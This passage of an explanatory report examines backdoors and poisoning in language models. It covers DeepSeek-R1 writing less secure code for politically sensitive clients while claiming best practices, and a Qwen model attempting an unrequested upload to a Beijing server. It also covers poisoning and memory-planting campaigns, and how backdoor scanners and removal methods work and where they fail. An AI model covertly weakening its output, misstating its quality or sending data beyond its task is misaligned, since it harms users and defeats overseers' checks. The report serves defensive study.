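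DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 27.2% of its answers when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt included no such description. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight more insecure answers in every 100. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, also made the code significantly less secure. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always agreed.

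A programmer might not have noticed anything wrong. One answer, for a financial institution in Tibet, included an assurance that the code followed PayPal's best practices, although the code had serious security holes and would not run. In a later test, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community. The model produced one that looked complete, with a sign-up form and an account management page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

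The statistical evidence is weaker than it may appear from the total number of requests, because each description of the client had only 250 answers. The 27.2% figure represents 68 answers. With 121 descriptions, about six would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance even if none had any effect, and CrowdStrike does not mention correcting for this. There is probably a real effect, because Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong would be unlikely to stand out together by chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

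The model that judged whether the code was vulnerable also made mistakes. A person checked 85 of its verdicts and found that 91% were right. If the model made the same mistakes with and without the political references, they would make the measured difference of eight percentage points smaller than the true one. They could create a false difference only if the references made the model more likely to label code vulnerable, for instance because the word "Tibet" appeared in it.

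CrowdStrike tested the downloaded model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek might use in its own app, so the behaviour comes from the model's parameters. It also depends on a feature of the input. There is no evidence that anyone planted the behaviour, and CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code.

The company suggests a more innocent explanation. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. The model could have learned to associate certain groups with bad things, which could then have affected its work on unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The refusals look more like intended censorship, because the model often wrote a detailed plan for the code in its private reasoning and then replied with a stock refusal.

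The small size of the effect is also evidence against a deliberate backdoor. Mada's planted backdoors worked in all 613 test cases, while an attacker who relied on DeepSeek-R1's quirk would get insecure code only slightly more often than without it. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares the model to Grok, which suggests a simpler description, that both models reflect the politics of the people who control them.

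The quirk can spread to other models. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had based on Llama and trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and it often showed even stronger effects. A business could therefore acquire such a fault with a model of different origin, without anyone having intended it.

In October 2026, *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported a similar result for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Its code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the prompt described the code as being for a US defence contractor, and the model systematically wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Finding the same kind of fault in a second model makes chance a less likely explanation, but it is much weaker evidence of intent, since similar training could have produced the fault accidentally at both companies.

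### An upload to Beijing

The most widely discussed suspicion of 2026 also concerned an Alibaba model. Cohere, a Canadian developer of competing models, had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools, but then looked through a temporary folder, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere had disconnected the test machine from the internet.

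*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Cohere's Nick Frosst warning that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". On an ordinary office computer, the user would probably have received the detection rule and never known about the upload. Cohere couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate, and researchers who spoke to TechCrunch thought it was more likely an accidental result of training.

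Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, which fits either a rare trigger or a random error. The company got a normal answer when it ran the same prompt again, but a backdoor as reliable as the one in Hu and colleagues' largest model would also give a normal answer half the time. Twenty normal answers in a row would be much stronger evidence against a backdoor, since the chance of getting them with one that reliable is about one in a million.

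Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes a different test by another security company. Its researchers replayed the recorded incident 64 times, each time letting the model continue from just before it chose an address. The model produced 52 different addresses, some of them invalid, which makes it less likely that someone had trained it to send data to one particular server.

The replays began after the model had already started the upload. Wes (2026) points out in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that they show where the model might send something but do not measure how often it would decide to send anything. He concludes that the evidence supports an attempted unsafe action but does not prove a backdoor. Nobody has identified a trigger or anyone who might have planted one.

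### Poisoned public text

Some people poison public text on purpose. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes campaigners who hope to make the chatbots useless, and warns of a large risk of collateral damage. One method, in use since early 2025, is an endless maze of meaningless pages that traps the programs collecting training text. An anonymous project called Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, asks website owners to feed these programs faulty text and code.

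These campaigns aim to make models worse in general, so their poison has no trigger. No one has published a measurement of their effect on the replies of any commercial chatbot. Outside researchers would find this hard to measure because they would need two versions of the same model, one trained with the poisoned pages and one without. Laboratory results, such as the 250 documents that made models produce gibberish, are not a substitute because those researchers knew exactly what their models had been trained on.

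Propaganda networks try to get chatbots to repeat particular claims. The best-studied example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims about 33% of the time.

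*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. Only 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's websites. Most of these references were in answers to questions on which better sources had published little. Different questions probably explain much of the gap between this 5% and NewsGuard's 33%. NewsGuard also uses prompts that assume a false claim is true or ask for an article promoting it, and a curious user is less likely to write such prompts.

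Neither study shows that propaganda changed a model. The chatbots could search the web, and seven of the ten in NewsGuard's test cited specific articles from the network, which suggests that they found the articles while answering. If so, the claims would disappear from the replies once the search tool excluded the network's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found that injected text can get into training data, but that is only the first step towards a measurable effect on replies.

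A single comment may be enough to influence a chatbot that searches the web. *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to deceive ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit"; Antipov, 2026) describes research in which short comments by ordinary users swayed the answers of AI search services.

Text can also contaminate a model without anyone meaning to poison it. *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that users have seen Chinese gambling phrases appear in unrelated ChatGPT conversations. Researchers have found suspicious numbers of spam phrases in the vocabularies of language models, the lists of tokens from which they build text. Spammers presumably wrote most of this material to attract gamblers, and it reached the models because there was so much of it. No common cause or coordinated attack is known. To a user, though, a random gambling phrase might look much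 like the effect of a backdoor.

### Why there may be no confirmed case

A backdoor in a deployed service could easily remain secret. Banerjee, who writes about AI security for the policy institute IAPS, observes that the most successful sabotage operations are the ones the public never hears about, because victims are reluctant to admit them and attackers have no reason to publicize them. Backdoors with rare triggers are also harder to discover, since months might pass before anyone happened to use the trigger.

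A customer who set off a backdoor in an automated reply system would see one strange reply. Only the operator has the logs that might show a pattern, and the operator may not know much about the model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), together with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It found that these models were already widely used but that much of this use was hard to track, because a company can download a model, adapt it and build it into another product under a new name. The committee wants an American alternative, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but a model's origin is hard to trace whatever country it comes from.

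Intent is even harder to prove. Outsiders could run DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen on their own machines and reproduce the suspicious behaviour, but they could not tell whether anyone had intended it without the training data or testimony from someone involved. They could not even examine the model behind a service such as Fin.

A simple calculation shows how much the silence can tell us. Suppose there are $k$ backdoors in public services, and each has an independent probability $d$ of having become public by now. The probability that none has is

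$$P(\text{no public case})=(1-d)^k$$

| Backdoors in use | Each has a 1% chance of becoming public | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 3% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | about 0% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% | about 0% |

There are no confirmed cases, which would be unlikely if even five backdoors existed and half of all backdoors came to light. But if only one in 100 came to light, there could be 50 and the public would still probably know of none.

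Which column applies depends on what the backdoor does. People noticed the changes in Tay and Grok within hours, so a popular chatbot that insulted customers in response to a common phrase would probably cause a scandal. Investigators might still not prove that a backdoor was to blame. The lack of any such case is fairly good evidence that backdoors of this kind are rare. For a backdoor that slants advice about one product, the 1% column may be more realistic, and the lack of cases is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare.

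The lack of reported backdoor attacks may be because there are easier ways to influence a chatbot's replies, rather than because attacks go undetected. The person who changed Grok's instructions needed only access to the system prompt, and outsiders can use prompt injection. Microsoft also found 31 companies trying to plant lasting preferences in an AI assistant's memory, the notes that it keeps about a user between conversations. The companies used more than 50 prompts, hidden behind buttons that offer to summarise a web page, to try to get the assistant to treat them as trusted sources in later conversations.

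These were real businesses seeking favourable recommendations, which a seller might also seek through a backdoor. The method reaches only people who click the button, but it can start working the same day.

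## Tests of detection and removal

Nobody has confirmed a backdoor in a reply service, so an operator worried about its own model has to test it without knowing the trigger. Researchers have developed defences that act on the training data, the finished model or its output, and others that retrain the model. The defences a business can use depend on how much access it has to the model and its training data.

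| Where the defence acts | What the defender needs | Open to a business that rents a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The training examples | No, except for examples it supplies itself |
| Finished model | Usually the model's files, sometimes only its token probabilities | Only if the provider reveals the probabilities |
| Output | The replies, and for some methods the token probabilities | Yes, for checks that need only the replies |
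| Retraining | The parameters and control of training | Generally not |

The garden centre rents a finished service, so it can do little more than read Fin's replies, filter them and send test messages. Intercom, which trains the model, could use all four kinds of defence.

Defences that act on training data have worked well against particular harms. Toxicity filters nearly eliminated planted abuse in Weeks and colleagues' chatbots, and differential privacy stopped almost all the data theft in the Smart Reply study. Neither result is strong evidence that these defences would stop polite, slanted advice. A developer who starts from a downloaded model often can't inspect its training data, and Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) note in *ToxScreen* that an attacker might have deleted the poisoned part. The developer then has to examine the model itself.

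### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the scanner needs no further training and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three observations: backdoored models tend to repeat their poisoned training text, process a trigger in an unusual way, and often react to approximate versions of it.

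The scanner first gets the model to leak training text. In a chat model's input, special markers show where each message begins. The scanner supplies only the markers that normally come before the user's message, and the model generates the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. In the researchers' tests, 42% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the base model and the type of backdoor.

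The software then groups similar texts, looks for strings of characters that recur in the largest group, and cuts these strings into short candidates. It places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary questions and computes

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of questions, and the weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts. A low total suggests a trigger.

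$L_{\text{attn}}$ concerns attention, which determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger draw on each other, while the other tokens in the message draw little on them. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, using the entropy $H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$. If four tokens are equally likely, $H$ is about 1.39, and if one is certain, $H$ is 0. A trigger that makes the model produce a fixed sentence makes the output almost certain, so $H$ is close to 0. $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how improbable the model's normal reply becomes when the candidate trigger is present.

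Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. To find a backdoor that produces a fixed output, it submits 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the replies are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate raises this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. To find a backdoor that produces insecure code, it checks whether a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security holes.

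The candidate doesn't have to be the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In 2026 experiments on several attacks, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that words other than the planted trigger can work.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output (88%) and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

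These results are good, but the 41 models were much alike. They had the same trigger and planted insult, and differed in base model, training method and random seed. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples for the models they made themselves. The prankster at the garden centre controls 0.5% of the conversations, so a model might memorise his 50 conversations much less well.

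In three of the five misses, the scanner chose a piece of the planted insult instead of the trigger. An analyst who read the list of candidates would probably have noticed it. In the other two, the software lost the trigger when it looked for recurring strings.

There were no false alarms in 13 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model came close to being flagged because an odd phrase about studying biology made its replies unusually similar. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would matter on a large public site. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, scanning 1,000 models would produce about ten false alarms and at most one real detection.

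### Replies that vary

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response and can miss other kinds of backdoor. It can't examine a model available only through a provider's interface. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

The scanner would probably miss the penguin backdoor, even though the planted sentence is fixed. Each reply about a sundial answers a different question and then adds the same five-word remark. If two replies each contain 30 distinct words and share only those five, they have 5 of their 55 combined words in common, or 9%. The similarity score averages this measure with the overlap in short runs of words and the share of identical replies, so it would stay far below 0.5.

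A backdoor that slants advice about hoses would be harder still. For insecure code, the researchers had a program that could count security holes, and they also changed the weights in the formula. Someone writing a comparable test for unfair product advice would have to guess what the attacker wanted.

The first step may also fail when the trigger is a topic or a way of speaking. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor reacted to users who seemed obsessed with a fictional series. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have set it off. The texts were only 30 tokens long and the test did not run the whole scanner, but a single weak clue gives the later steps little information about the trigger.

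Hughes and colleagues tested detection on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender knew what kind of harm to look for but had no clean copy of the model. Three methods that build up a trigger step by step never recovered the planted one. A simpler search tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often they produced the harm. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests.

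The search had an advantage that a real defender would lack, because the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list. A high success rate also did not prove that a model had a backdoor. In one model, 97% of the random tokens produced the harmful result, so the fact that the trigger ranked first was not evidence of a backdoor.

The attack closest to slanted product advice made models speak negatively of one famous person. The strongest version on each base model worked in 55% to 100% of replies that discussed him. Any discussion of him triggered the attack, so there was no special word that a token search could find.

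Researchers have also tried to work back from a known harm to a trigger defined by its meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger. A developer who still has the starting model can compare it with the fine-tuned version, as in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). One backdoor in that study resembles the penguin example in that the model answers normally but adds a remark about whales.

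### Searching for the planted output

A defender can look for the text that a trigger produces instead of the trigger itself. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this without trying every possible sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3.4\times10^{31}$ possible sequences of seven tokens, but only 32,000 possible first tokens.

BAIT starts the replies to 20 ordinary prompts with the same token and checks whether the model continues them all in the same way. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. If the replies begin with "Click", a clean model might continue with national parks after one question and a recipe after another. A model trained to send people to a web address tends to continue both replies with an invitation to visit that address, even without the trigger. BAIT averages the probabilities along the most promising continuation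 and reports a backdoor if the average is above 0.9.

The researchers tested BAIT on 153 models. In the main comparison, which covered 122 of them, its average ROC-AUC was 0.98. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Five older methods adapted for the purpose averaged between 0.60 and 0.64. A scan took about 13 minutes on average, but 40 minutes for a model with a 256,000-token vocabulary.

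BAIT needs token probabilities but not the model's files. Shen and colleagues tested it on three OpenAI models that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three and recovered two of the planted texts exactly. A business that rents a model directly could use BAIT if the provider supplies token probabilities. The garden centre could not, because a chat window shows only the finished reply.

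Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they tried BAIT on their own models. They report detection rates of 43%, 77% and 92% for three groups of models, compared with 67%, 83% and 100% for their scanner. The BAIT rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of the stated sizes, so they may be wrong. The researchers also found that BAIT often ranked a harmless phrase above the planted one, so a language model had to judge which text was suspicious. That check might well miss planted text that seems harmless, such as praise for penguins.

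Varied output also makes backdoors harder to detect with BAIT. Shen and colleagues planted up to 20 wordings of the same political endorsement, so that no single continuation was certain. With 10% of the training examples poisoned, the attack worked about half the time, but BAIT's scores were 0.84 and 0.53, both below its threshold for flagging a backdoor. The text it recovered still had the right meaning, so a person reading it might have spotted the endorsement, though a mild preference for one product, such as a hose, would be harder to recognise.

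### Replacing suspicious tokens

CleanGen, from 2024, acts while the model is writing. Li et al. run a second, usually weaker model alongside the suspect one and compare how probable each finds the next token. The suspicion score for token $x_t$ is

$$s_t=\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})}$$

where $P$ comes from the suspect model and $P_{\text{ref}}$ from the second one. If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and lets the second model choose a replacement. For instance, if the garden centre's model gives "penguins" a probability of 0.9 after a delivery date and the second model gives it 0.001, the score is 900 and the penguins disappear.

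| Planted behaviour | Success without a defence | With CleanGen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slanted sentiment | 35% | 2% |
| Unwanted computer code | 45% | 0% |
| Brand mentions | 20% | 0% |
| Harmful replies in longer conversations | 65% | 2% |
| Harmful replies to single messages | 77% | 3% |

CleanGen's result for slanted sentiment is encouraging, because many detectors have trouble with this kind of attack. CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens in replies to clean inputs. Reply quality hardly changed, and generating a token took 1.3 times as long on average.

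But it cannot guarantee a fair reply. If each token in a ten-token sentence is five times as probable in the suspect model as in the second model, no token reaches the limit of 20, but the whole sentence is $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, times as probable. A model could therefore express a slant through a series of small preferences. Later tests by Das and colleagues on slanted replies also found an improvement, but under nearly ideal conditions.

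The second model must not have the same backdoor as the first, though CleanGen still worked when the second model had a different backdoor. Both models must also divide text into the same tokens. In practice, this makes CleanGen a tool for whoever runs the first model.

A business that sees only the replies has simpler options. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects unusual changes in the meaning of replies. The system caught 85% of the backdoored replies and raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only one backdoored model. It would probably work less well on slanted advice, since a reply that recommends the wrong hose means almost the same as one that recommends the right hose. Sun and colleagues' method of estimating the message from the reply has a similar weakness.

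### Planting and erasing a known backdoor

A developer who can retrain a model may be able to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Li, Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this in *Simulate and Eliminate*. When the trigger is known, they train the model to reply normally to messages that contain it. When it is unknown, they train an artificial prompt that produces the attacker's output, then train the model to reply normally to that prompt. Li et al. point out that in this second case the defender needs to know at least part of what the attacker wanted the model to write.

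*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, from June 2026, describes a method that requires the defender to know only the general aim of the attack. The defender plants a second backdoor with the same aim and a known trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger. If the two backdoors share many of the same internal mechanisms, erasing the second should also disable the first.

To test this idea, the researchers measured how a trigger $t$ changes the model's internal activity $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, averaged over a set of messages $D$:

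$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(x\text{ with }t)-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

They then compared the directions of these changes for different triggers, on a scale where 1 means identical. From the middle layers onward, similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for a word and a writing style. Similar outputs may explain part of this, since all the backdoors made the model answer harmful requests.

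The main experiment used 200 examples to plant the second backdoor and 200 to erase it. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. BEEAR is an older removal method that looks for a shared shift in the model's internal activity. GPT-4o rated reply quality from 0 to 10, and the last column gives the range across the three backdoors.

| Defence | Success, word trigger | Success, style trigger | Success, sentence-structure trigger | Reply quality |
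|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Training on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Second backdoor, then removal | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

Planting the second backdoor seems to have made the new method effective, because ordinary training on refusals worked much less well. This comparison is important because the researchers counted every answer without a refusal as a successful attack, so merely teaching the model to refuse more often would also have lowered the measured success rate.

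The method did not always preserve reply quality. On a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, it reduced the attack's success rate from between 55% and 87% to at most 1%, but reply quality also fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. This is a drop of about 10% to 13%, although the paper reports no substantial loss. An operator who used the method as a precaution might therefore reduce the quality of a model that never had a backdoor. Quality did not drop when the researchers planted the second backdoor during the original fine-tuning instead of adding it later.

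The test most relevant to a reply service used a backdoor that put a fixed insult before an otherwise normal answer. On the Mistral model, the backdoor's success rate fell from at least 96% to at most 3%, and quality fell by about 0.6 points.

The defence depends on knowing the attacker's aim. Erasing a planted backdoor for insults did not reliably remove an attacker's backdoor for harmful requests. The researchers suggest planting several backdoors at once to cover different aims, but this would cost more and might lower quality further. They did not test the defence against an attacker who expected it. For slanted product advice, the operator would have to plant a slant and hope that it resembled the attacker's. Nobody has reported whether this works.

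Deleting part of a model is unlikely to remove a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues deleted up to 90% of various components from backdoored models. The attacks' success rates at producing the planted negative sentiment then rose to between 61% and 81%, even though the models' scores on general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing.

### Auditing a classifier by its explanations

Defending a model is easier when it can only choose from a list of labels. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (August 2026), Liu and Zou tested a way to audit language models used as classifiers, for instance to sort messages by topic. The audit needs no access to the model's files or token probabilities, so a business could use it on a rented model.

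The auditor asks the model for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then checks whether the summary reflects the message. The score is

$$D(x)=1-\max\{G_{\text{words}}(x,r),\,G_{\text{clause}}(x,r)\}$$

Here $G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the meaningful words in the summary $r$ that also occur in the message $x$, and $G_{\text{clause}}$ measures how closely the summary matches the most similar clause. If a backdoored spam filter labels an advertisement for watches "not spam" and summarizes it as a customer's question about a delivery, the summary shares little with the message and gets a high score.

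In tests on two models with 7 billion parameters, the models gave the planted label for at least 98.7% of triggered inputs before the audit. On four of five tasks, no more than 2% of these attacks passed the audit, which raised false alarms on at most 3.7% of clean inputs. Results were less consistent on the fifth task, sorting news by topic, where about half of the attacks with one type of trigger still passed on one model.

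Liu and Zou's method can compare the summary with the message without fixed labels, but it needs them to decide whether the score is suspicious. For each label, they collect clean examples that the model gave that label and use them to set a separate limit. A chatbot's replies aren't grouped by label, so the garden centre would have no equivalent set of examples to compare an answer about hoses with.

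The second audit depends even more on labels. The model quotes passages that support its decision. The auditor then asks the model to classify those passages on their own, and also removes them from the message to see whether the label changes. These checks work because the auditor can tell immediately whether two labels agree. If the model wrote free-text replies instead, the auditor would have to judge whether a difference in wording or advice mattered.

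The second audit targets attackers who also plant convincing explanations. It helped, but between 46% and 63% of these attacks still passed when the auditor allowed false alarms on 10% of clean inputs. Liu and Zou warn against treating their results as a guarantee for open-ended generation. A reply service could still use the audit on classifiers that route messages or filter replies, if those classifiers can output explanations for their decisions.

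### What the theorems prove

Some backdoors can escape every practical test, at least in theory. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Roughly, a backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $T$,

$$\big|\Pr[T(M_{\text{clean}})=1]-\Pr[T(M_{\text{backdoor}})=1]\big|\le\text{negl}(n)$$

The test outputs 1 when it reports a backdoor. The number $n$ sets the level of security, and $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than one divided by any power of $n$. The test therefore reports a backdoor almost equally often whether or not there is one.

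The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe. An attacker who supplies the model can then plant a backdoor that testers cannot feasibly find by sending inputs and reading outputs. Even with a clean copy for comparison, they could not feasibly find a single input on which the two models differ.

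Another theorem holds even when the tester can inspect all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a much narrower range of simple models that use random features, and it assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard. The attacker needs to tamper only with the random numbers used in training.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extended the theory in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that the supplier obfuscates the model before release, rewriting it so that inspection does not reveal how it works, and that this rewriting meets a very strong cryptographic standard. Under this and other standard cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor can remain undetectable even to a tester who has the parameters. For language models, they also assume a method of hiding a secret signal in ordinary-looking text.

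These theorems mean that a clean scan can never prove that a model from an untrusted supplier is safe. But they show only that certain carefully built backdoors are undetectable. A prankster who adds conversations to a log does not control the random numbers used in training or the form in which the supplier releases the model. Developers of open-weight models don't normally obfuscate them in the way Kalavasis and colleagues assume, and a business could reject a model that was obfuscated.

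A clean scan can still be useful evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor of the kind in Microsoft's main test. If the scanner finds 88% of such backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. For a kind that the scanner finds only 10% of the time, a clean result would lower the same 1% chance to 0.9%.

The first theorem also applies poorly to a backdoor meant to reach ordinary customers, because it requires inputs that nobody could find by trial. If one message in 1,000 asks about the attacker's chosen hose, a random sample of 3,000 customer messages has a 95% chance of including at least one such message. The tester would then probably receive a slanted reply, but the slant would be hard to recognise without a clean model's reply for comparison.
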